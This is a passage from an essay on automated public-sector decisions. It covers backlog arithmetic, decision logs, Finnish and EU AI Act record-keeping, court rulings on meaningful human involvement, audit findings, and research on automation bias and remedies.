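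The rules on examining applications contain no such default for the national unit. It must issue or refuse the authorisation before the deadline, but the rules do not treat the authorisation as granted if it does neither. The traveller would then miss her flight even if the hit was harmless.

Nobody has yet tested these limits on real applications. eu-LISA's *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*, a page by the agency that runs the EU's border databases, states that ETIAS isn't operating and that nobody can apply. The official website used to give the last quarter of 2026 as the start date. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026) reports that EU authorities removed that date after problems with the related Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at the border. On 17 October, Rowland (2026)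 reported in *ETIAS* that a 2026 launch was unlikely and that there was no new date.

### How a backlog grows

A deadline of 96 hours is realistic only if officials can handle cases as fast as they arrive. If a national agency processes 10,000 cases a day and sends 4 percent of them to a team of 20 officials, the team receives 400 cases a day. At a normal pace of 18 cases each, the officials finish 360, so the queue grows by 40 a day. After 50 working days, 2,000 cases are waiting, or about 5.6 days' work. An applicant whose case joins the queue then will wait longer than the deadline allows.

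The agency may not notice for some time. If officials take the oldest case first, the 18,000 cases they have finished by then waited only about 2.5 working days on average, because the early ones hardly waited at all. An official who gave an applicant this average as an estimate would promise a decision in less than half the time it will take. Dividing the number of cases ahead of the applicant by the number the office finishes each day gives a better estimate.

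For a queue that has stopped growing, the operations researcher John Little proved a simple formula in 1961, which people now call Little's law:

L = λW

The average wait in days is W = L / λ, where L is the average number of cases waiting and λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per day. Suppose the agency hires enough staff to keep up with 400 new cases a day but does not reduce its backlog of 2,000. The average wait is then 2,000 / 400 = 5 working days, and it stays there as long as the backlog remains at 2,000. To cut the wait to one day, the agency has to reduce the backlog to 400.

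Little's law holds whatever order officials take cases in, so it gives no information about who waits longest. If they take the newest cases first, some applicants get an answer within the hour and others wait for months, while the average wait still looks acceptable. The agency should also report the age of the oldest open case.

The next table shows what happens to the 2,000 waiting cases if the agency makes one change after day 50.

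| Change | New cases per day | Finished per day | The 2,000 waiting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 360 | Grow by 40 a day |
| 22 officials | 400 | 396 | Grow by 4 a day |
| 23 officials | 400 | 414 | Gone after about 143 working days |
| 25 officials | 400 | 450 | Gone after 40 working days |
| 3.5 percent of cases escalated | 350 | 360 | Gone after 200 working days |
| 3 percent of cases escalated | 300 | 360 | Gone after about 33 working days |

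With 23 officials, the agency would have almost no spare capacity. If one of them is off sick, the queue starts growing again. Managers who plan for the average number of cases will therefore see a backlog after every busy week or flu season, so they need spare capacity to keep a short deadline.

A small change in the threshold for escalation would clear the backlog faster than five more officials and may cost the least, but the program would then decide 100 cases a day that were previously escalated as too doubtful. The agency also can't do this with judgements that the law reserves for an official, which may be most of the 400. For these, it has to pay for more staff or ask the legislature for simpler rules.

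It could also ask each official to finish 20 cases a day instead of 18, which would stop the growth without new staff. In a working day of seven and a half hours, each case would then get 22.5 minutes instead of 25. Even that small cut may lead an official to save time by not asking for a payslip.

### What the record should contain

An authority can tell a shortage of staff from a broken notice only if it records the separate parts of the wait. It needs five times: when the process stopped, when the official received notice, when he opened the file, when he decided, and when the process resumed. With these belong the trigger, the official's identity and authority, the material he saw, and his reasons. A log for Lind's case might look like this:

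| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov, 10:15 | Suspended | Trigger: income of 25,100 euros is above the limit of 24,000. Version 7 of the rules. |
| 4 Nov, 08:15 | Notice | To Berg, official for heating allowances. First attempt failed on 3 Nov at 10:15. |
| 9 Nov, 10:15 | Opened | By Berg. Copy of the register entries and of Lind's statement as he saw them. |
| 9 Nov, 10:40 | Payslip requested | From Lind, by 16 Nov. |
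| 11 Nov, 09:10 | Payslip received | Copy added to the file. |
| 11 Nov, 14:00 | Decided | Special hardship: yes. Amount: 300 euros. Reasons: husband died in September, income has fallen to one part-time salary, which covers part of the heating costs. |
| 11 Nov, 14:01 | Resumed | Facts unchanged. Payment of 300 euros ordered. |

The whole wait lasted 195 hours and 46 minutes, a little over eight days.

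| Part of the wait | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Suspended | Notice | 22 hours |
| Queueing | Notice | Opened | 122 hours |
| Handling | Opened | Decided | 51 hours 45 minutes |
| Final check | Decided | Resumed | 1 minute |

More than 60 percent of the wait was queueing, which included a weekend, and another 22 hours passed because the first notice failed. Berg spent 46 and a half hours of the handling time waiting for Lind's payslip. That leaves five and a quarter hours in which he had what he needed but hadn't yet taken the next step, and he was presumably working on other files for most of that time. The total alone could therefore make Berg seem slower than he was. More staff would shorten the queueing, but repairing the notice system would save 22 hours at no cost.

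The log has to contain a copy of the material, because a link to the tax register would show whatever the register contains later. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If Berg notices that he typed 300 instead of 330, he should enter the correction on a new line with its own time. The log should also record reminders and reassignments. Otherwise, if the case passes to a substitute on 18 November, the log would show that it had waited 14 days for an official who received it that morning.

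The authority should be able to calculate waiting times in both elapsed hours and working hours. Elapsed hours measure how long Lind waited in a cold house, including the weekend, while working hours help a manager judge whether Berg has too many files. The statistics should also include unfinished cases, because otherwise they omit the cases that nobody has opened.

### What the law requires authorities to record

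Finland's rules come closest to requiring a general record of human involvement. *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023) added chapter 6a to the Information Management Act. Under section 28a, an authority must be able to show, for at least five years after an automated decision, which processing rules the program applied and at which stages a person took part. In Lind's case, the town would have to show that Berg assessed the hardship, but not that her file waited five days before he opened it.

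Section 28c requires the authority to monitor whether the content of its automated decisions is correct and to name a person responsible for this. If it discovers an error that may affect the content of a decision, it must correct the procedure without delay and document the error, its consequences and how it responded. A failed notice that made Lind wait another day but left her 300 euros unchanged would probably not count as such an error. It would count if the delay led Berg to rely on an outdated income figure.

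The same amendment extended what an authority must record in its case register under section 26. The register must contain the authority's measures in a case and the documents connected with them at different stages, the times at which it drew up and sent its own documents, and the time of the decision that closed the case. An auditor can use these records to work out how long the whole case took, but can't reliably tell how long it waited for an official, because the register doesn't have to record separately when the program stopped or when an official opened the file.

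ETIAS has stricter record rules. When a national unit assesses an application, the information system must automatically record in the file the date and time of each operation, the data linked to the hit, and the staff member who assessed the risk. That person must add the result and the justification. A 2021 amendment requires much the same for the central unit's check. An auditor should be able to reconstruct most of the wait from these records, although the regulation doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

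Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

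A statistical model that the town uses to assess entitlement to a benefit would normally be high-risk under Annex III of the act. A program that only follows rules written by people is generally not an AI system, so none of this applies to it. Even for the model, the log may end when the model returns 0.62 for Lind, because her wait takes place in the town's case system, which may be a separate product with its own records.

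Article 12 mentions duration only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems' logs must record when each use starts and ends, and identify the people who verified the results. The start and end times give the length of the search, which may finish long before anyone verifies the match.

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, and to high-risk systems embedded in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. The act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

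None of these Finnish or EU provisions expressly requires an authority to record how long a case waited for an official. A legislature could close the gap at little expense by adding two events to the Finnish register: when a program stops for an official and when the official opens the file. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for this purpose. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA lasted more than five years, and a log that the town deletes after six months may be gone before a court first asks for it.

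### The value of the log and the surveillance of staff

Lind can use the log to show that the town caused most of the delay and that she took less than two days to send her payslip. This matters if she complains about undue delay or if a court has to decide who should bear the costs. The log also shows what information Berg had when he decided. If she wrote about her electric heating and the copy in the log doesn't include it, she has a strong argument that he decided on an incomplete file. Under ETIAS, travellers who appeal against a refusal have access to the information in their application file, subject to data-protection rules.

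A court can use the recorded times to check whether an approval came before the payment it was supposed to authorise. The times are even more useful to auditors, who can examine thousands of cases. The tax office in Rhineland-Palatinate objected to recording unchanged risk classes because of the extra work. That objection is weaker for times that the software records automatically, though officials still have to write their reasons.

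The same entries also record Berg's working day in detail, including when he opened his first file, how many he finished before lunch, and that a colleague needs 15 minutes where he needs 25. A manager with a backlog of 2,000 cases will be tempted to rank officials by speed. Officials who know this can improve their figures by approving the program's draft or choosing files with an obvious answer. The statistics would then look better because officials had stopped doing the work the cases were sent to them for.

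The handling time of a single case is also poor evidence of an official's diligence. Berg may open a file, answer the telephone for 20 minutes and then decide in two minutes. He may also read a printed copy on the train, which the log wouldn't record. But very short times across hundreds of cases justify a closer look, because nobody can read a payslip and a page of text in four seconds.

Data-protection law protects Berg as well as Lind, because the log contains personal data about both of them. The town may collect only what it needs for a specified purpose and may not freely use it for another. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people can learn when and why a company's employees looked at their data. They can't demand the names of employees who acted on the company's instructions unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively, and even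 then the employees' rights must be taken into account. An official who decides a case has a weaker claim to anonymity than a clerk who only opened the file, because Lind has to know who decided her case to object that he was her former landlord or had no authority over hardship payments.

German law gives staff councils in federal agencies a say before their employer introduces technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. Authorities elsewhere would be wise to involve their staff too, because officials who distrust the log will find ways around it. They might open every new file on arrival to stop the queueing clock, but not read it until a week later.

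I think it is right for the log to name the official in each file, because a judgement that the law reserves for an authorised person is worth little if nobody can establish who made it. That doesn't justify giving managers a daily ranking of officials. They can plan staffing with figures for the whole team, and look at one official's times when there is a complaint, an audit or a clear sign that he isn't reading his files. The town doesn't need to record keystrokes, mouse movements or time spent on each page, which would reveal far more about Berg than about why Lind waited.

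## What officials do with the cases they receive

The log for Ms Lind's case shows that Mr Berg opened her file, asked for a payslip and gave reasons for granting 300 euros. Many entries will show less, for example that an official opened a case and agreed with the program's draft. Such an entry looks the same whether the official checked the draft or approved it without checking. The law treats the two differently, and courts have begun to ask for proof of which happened.

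### The test of meaningful human involvement

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on three Dutch judgments, summarises the basic test in the European data-protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. Human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, goes into more detail. The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria, which would apply to Berg like this:

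| What the person should do or have | What this means for Berg |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when this can still affect the outcome | He sees the case before the letter goes out. |
| Be able to influence the outcome | The program accepts an answer that differs from its draft. |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | He may find hardship without asking his manager. |
| Understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | He knows that the income figure is last year's. |
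| Take the relevant data and factors into account | He reads Lind's statement and her payslip. |

The town can arrange most of this in advance, but nobody can guarantee that Berg will read the statement. The ICO therefore wants the person to apply the criteria to every decision. If Berg spot-checks 50 of 1,000 automatic refusals, the other 950 have had no meaningful human involvement. Entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. The organisation should also record how the person took part. The guidance may still change, since ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described it as forthcoming in November.

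The Dutch regulator consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the person intervening must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. In Lind's case, these include the text box. An official who sees only the program's inputs can repeat its comparison but can't add the information it lacked.

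One official can pass this test for some people and fail it for others. When the ICO reviewed automated recruitment tools, most employers told it that their managers made the decisions and the tools only supported them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager whose screen marks candidates red, amber or green. She was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though she clicked on each candidate. Benefits officials could easily develop the same habit, because a low score makes a file seem not worth reading.

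### The Uber rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023, in one of the three judgments that Metikoš discusses. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the team to analyse other facts as well.

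The judges found that the decision was solely automated for three of the drivers, even though Uber's process appeared to require approval from two people. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the result, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not show that its Krakow team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

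The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the judges thought made real human intervention plausible. An interview is good evidence of intervention because it can produce facts the software did not have, and it leaves a record. It isn't conclusive, since a manager can hold an interview and then follow the software's recommendation regardless of what the driver said.

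The organisation therefore has to show what its staff did in the individual case, but a protocol shows only what they were supposed to do. Berg's request for a payslip would be useful evidence for the town. The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a lower court later found that Uber had not done so for two of them. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026 over account blocks that nobody had reviewed first, and that the fine was the second-largest ever under EU privacy law.

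Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar approach to a public body in December 2023. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco describe the case in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*. The public employment service, AMS, had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' prospects from data such as age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities. The program sorted jobseekers into three groups so that counsellors could concentrate on the middle group. A lower court had found Article 22 inapplicable because staff had the final say.

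The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed. Following the SCHUFA judgment, it asked how strongly the score influenced the counsellors. AMS had instructed them not to accept the result unquestioningly, but the judges held that this instruction alone did not rule out that the score was decisive. They sent the case back to the lower court. An authority that wants to rely on its officials' independence therefore needs evidence of how they work, beyond the instructions it gives them.

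### Must the official ask whether the machine is reliable?

The safeguards for automated decisions in UK data-protection law do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if a model shaped the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that English common law then protects the applicant, because it requires a public authority to make reasonable inquiries before it decides. Huq thinks this duty covers the machine as well as the facts of the case.

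The duty takes its name from Tameside, an English council. After an election in the 1970s, the new councillors dropped an approved plan for comprehensive schools and decided to keep their grammar schools, which select pupils. Teachers threatened not to cooperate in the selection. The education secretary doubted that the council could finish it in time, considered the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had never found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

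An official like Berg should ask whether a refusal would cause special hardship, not whether 0.62 is high enough. Reasonable steps include asking for a payslip. On Huq's argument, they also include finding out whether the model is suitable and reliable, and the more the authority relies on it, the more it has to find out. Berg can't test a statistical model at his desk, but the town can test it once, break down the errors by type of case, and give him the results.

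The duty is limited because the authority itself decides how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, not merely because another check would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that such a lenient standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because once an authority depends heavily on a model, information about the model's reliability may become central to a rational decision.

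The cases Huq relies on did not involve AI, so a court could take a narrower view. But the argument would help applicants in practice. Lind could hardly prove that Berg had accepted a score without thinking, whereas she could more easily find out whether the town had ever tested the model on recently widowed applicants.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the system. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

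- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in the system or stop it.

Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most remote biometric identification, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing and border control.

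The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 and the logging duties, so Article 14 will not apply to models that assess entitlement to public benefits until December 2027.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats Article 14 as an aid to interpreting the GDPR, but the two have different requirements. A provider can comply with Article 14 by building a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working override button. The GDPR test also depends on how Berg uses them. A town could buy a system that complies with Article 14 and still issue solely automated decisions because nobody uses the button.

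### The Rhineland-Palatinate audit

German tax officials have a clear legal duty to look beyond the program's suggestions. They must examine everything in returns that the tax filter selects at random. Auditors from the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz visited four tax offices to check whether officials did this. The auditors looked at 1,164 income tax assessments, 488 of them from the random selection.

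The auditors found defects in 293 of the 488 randomly selected assessments, or 60 percent. On balance, the offices had set the tax more than 175,000 euros too low, or about 360 euros per assessment. Officials had also not properly checked almost 2.1 million euros of income and deductions. The auditors saw no difference in the breadth or depth of checking between these cases and ordinary ones, in which officials only have to deal with the program's notes.

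Taxpayers in Germany no longer send in most of their receipts, so a full examination should often lead to questions. Officials investigated the facts in only about one case in five. Even where a claim looked doubtful, they did not check simple facts, such as how far a taxpayer lived from work or how many days she had travelled there. In almost 40 percent of the cases, the office had not recorded the taxpayer's figures correctly. The files contained few notes on the facts or the legal reasoning.

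The state's tax authority replied that it had since taught officials why random cases matter and that they should examine these cases without dismissing any amount as too small to check. Most of the audited cases came from before this training, and the authority saw it as a first improvement that officials were now changing more returns. The reply is reasonable, but a higher rate of changes doesn't show that officials had started to examine whole returns, which only a repeat of the audit could establish.

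The auditors partly blamed vague instructions, since national rules called only for a "deeper" examination. They wanted rules requiring officials to request the necessary documents, look beyond what seems "credible and plausible", and write down their reasoning. The tax authority agreed to review its instructions.

To reach the 60 percent figure, the auditors counted a case as defective if an official had not clarified the facts sufficiently, even if the tax might have been right. They also had no comparison group of officials working without the filter, so time pressure or old habits, rather than trust in the program, may explain the result. Still, auditors in Bavaria and Berlin reported similar findings. These officials had the authority to change the result, the training for the job and an express duty to look at everything, but most of the time they did not examine cases properly.

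The failure also affects returns outside the state, because the national working groups that adjust the filter rely mainly on the random cases.

### What experiments and field studies have found

Researchers first noticed automation bias in cockpit crews, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. The tax officials' errors resemble the second kind.

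Recent experiments have mostly tested whether people notice a biased recommendation. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were about equally likely to follow either system, so having a person involved did not prevent discrimination.

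Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with comparable CVs. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants picked candidates of all races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of choices when the bias was strongest. Some did so even though they considered the advice poor. Nobody had to justify a choice to a real candidate, but the experiment shows that people who decide fairly on their own may stop doing so once they see a biased recommendation.

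Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 case studies from 2020 to 2025. They found that automation reduced officials' discretion most in employment services, where procedures were already standardised. Officials in welfare offices and courts kept more discretion, and police officers kept the most. The comparison is limited because 13 of the studies were about welfare and public health, four about employment services, and only one each about police and courts. The review also did not assess whether officials used their discretion well.

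Clerks at Polish job centres could override a profiling program's decisions but rarely did. From 2014, the program sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases.

An authority can judge an override rate only if it knows how often the program is wrong. A low rate could mean that the program was usually right. But if the program put 5 percent of people in the wrong profile, 500 of every 10,000 people would have the wrong one. Clerks would have changed 58 of those 10,000 profiles, so even if every change was a correction, they would have caught fewer than one error in eight.

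*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that complicate the idea that officials simply defer to machines. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found what the researchers call selective adherence. People were more likely to follow a negative prediction if it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person it was about, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

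The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families, many with a migration background, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal. Selective adherence is also hard to see in a single override rate. Officials might correct 20 percent of the program's errors overall, but 30 percent for one group and 10 percent for another.

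### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules on human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on a person to check or control an algorithm. He cites evidence suggesting that people can't do what these policies expect, and argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems acceptable without correcting them, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency and the developer can also blame that official if something goes wrong.

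Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public could then review these justifications, and a democratic body would have to approve them.

Much of this is convincing. An officer's signature on every Robodebt calculation would have made the scheme look careful, although its method was unlawful. AMS and Uber answered legal challenges by citing their staff's involvement. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors found that officials who were supposed to be the safeguard did their checks poorly.

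But people do correct errors in some settings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to send an investigator. A technical fault, which the staff did not know about, made the program show wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

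*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a later study of the same hotline by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared four years of decisions with what the program would have decided alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated was 9 percent with the staff's decisions and would have been 20 percent with the program's alone. The EU's Court of Justice noted that officials who review automated matches in air passengers' data reject most of them.

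The hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had information that the program lacked. A reviewer of airline bookings can compare a name and a date of birth with the entry in the database. In the hiring experiments, by contrast, the CVs gave participants no reason to prefer one candidate, so they had little basis for rejecting the recommendation. This comparison across studies can't prove that additional information makes the difference, but it fits the Dutch regulator's advice and the interview in the Uber case.

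Review reduces errors only if officials correct more than they introduce. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews them all and corrects 30 of the errors, but also wrongly changes 2 percent of the 950 correct drafts, which is 19 cases. Her 1,000 reviews reduce the number of errors from 50 to 39. If she wrongly changed 4 percent of the correct drafts, there would be 58 errors, more than if she had not reviewed them.

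Green's argument is strongest where a person serves only as a safety check on a program that could lawfully decide alone. There, an authority that can't show that its reviewers catch errors should fix the program or stop using it. A hardship clause is different because the law gives the judgement to Berg, and the program produces no answer for him to check. If he does it badly, the town has to improve the conditions he works under, because removing him would leave nobody with the legal authority to decide.

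### Remedies for uncritical approval

The best-supported remedy is to have officials judge a case before they see the machine's answer. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compares several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, including asking them to answer first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so officials may look for ways around them.

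These results support hiding the score from Berg until he has entered his finding. The program should store both his first and final answers. If he changes his mind in 200 cases and always moves towards the score, the town has reason to look more closely. Officials could get around this by entering a placeholder and copying the score afterwards, but the stored answers would show that too.

Written reasons have less direct support. The closest experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. The experiment tested accountability, which written reasons create only if someone reads them. An official could write "no special hardship apparent" in every file. Language models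 have made the problem worse, because an official can now produce a page of plausible reasons without forming a view. Berg's reasons should therefore name a fact from the file that the program did not use, or state that he looked for one and found none. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate also recommended written reasoning, but did not test its effect.

Planted test cases measure whether officials notice errors. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The town could add invented applications with wrong drafts to Berg's list and block any letter or payment in those cases. If he notices the error in 14 of 20 planted cases, his estimated detection rate is 70 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. Results from the whole office over a year would be more reliable and fairer to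 Berg.

Exposure to errors may make people more careful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid. Those who experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small, its task was very different from office work, and it tested failures in training rather than in daily work. Officials should know that planted cases exist, because secret tests would damage trust, as a secret ranking by speed would.

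The evidence for limiting workload as a remedy is mixed. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

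Officials need enough time to scrutinise a case properly, although more time doesn't guarantee better scrutiny. Berg can't ask for a payslip if he has to close the file within four minutes. The town could work out the minimum time needed by timing officials as they decide a sample of files properly, then staff the office to allow for it. This would protect officials better than telling them to be thorough.

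Many auditors favour a second signature. In Rhineland-Palatinate they proposed, without having tested the idea, that heads of section sign off random cases. They found that some other German states already used second signatures or quality-assurance units. The tax authority objected that the proposal did not fit a national plan for signatures, which would select cases by other criteria and by sampling.

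An older experiment gives reason to doubt that a second reviewer reduces errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with teams of two, and found that the teams followed the system's wrong directions and missed problems it failed to report just as often. Uber's use of two reviewers also failed to persuade the court in Amsterdam. In the experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions but no less likely to miss unreported problems, so training courses may not be a sufficient response when an audit criticises a tax authority.

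In these teams, both people watched the same system. A second official who sees Berg's signature and the program's draft is in a similar position, because Berg and the program seem to have checked the case already. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches is better designed, since it requires two people to verify the match separately. The town could have a second official decide one hardship case in 20 without seeing Berg's answer or any score. This would add about 5 percent to the office's work on these cases and show how often two careful officials disagree. The town needs to know that before it treats a disagreement with the program as an error.
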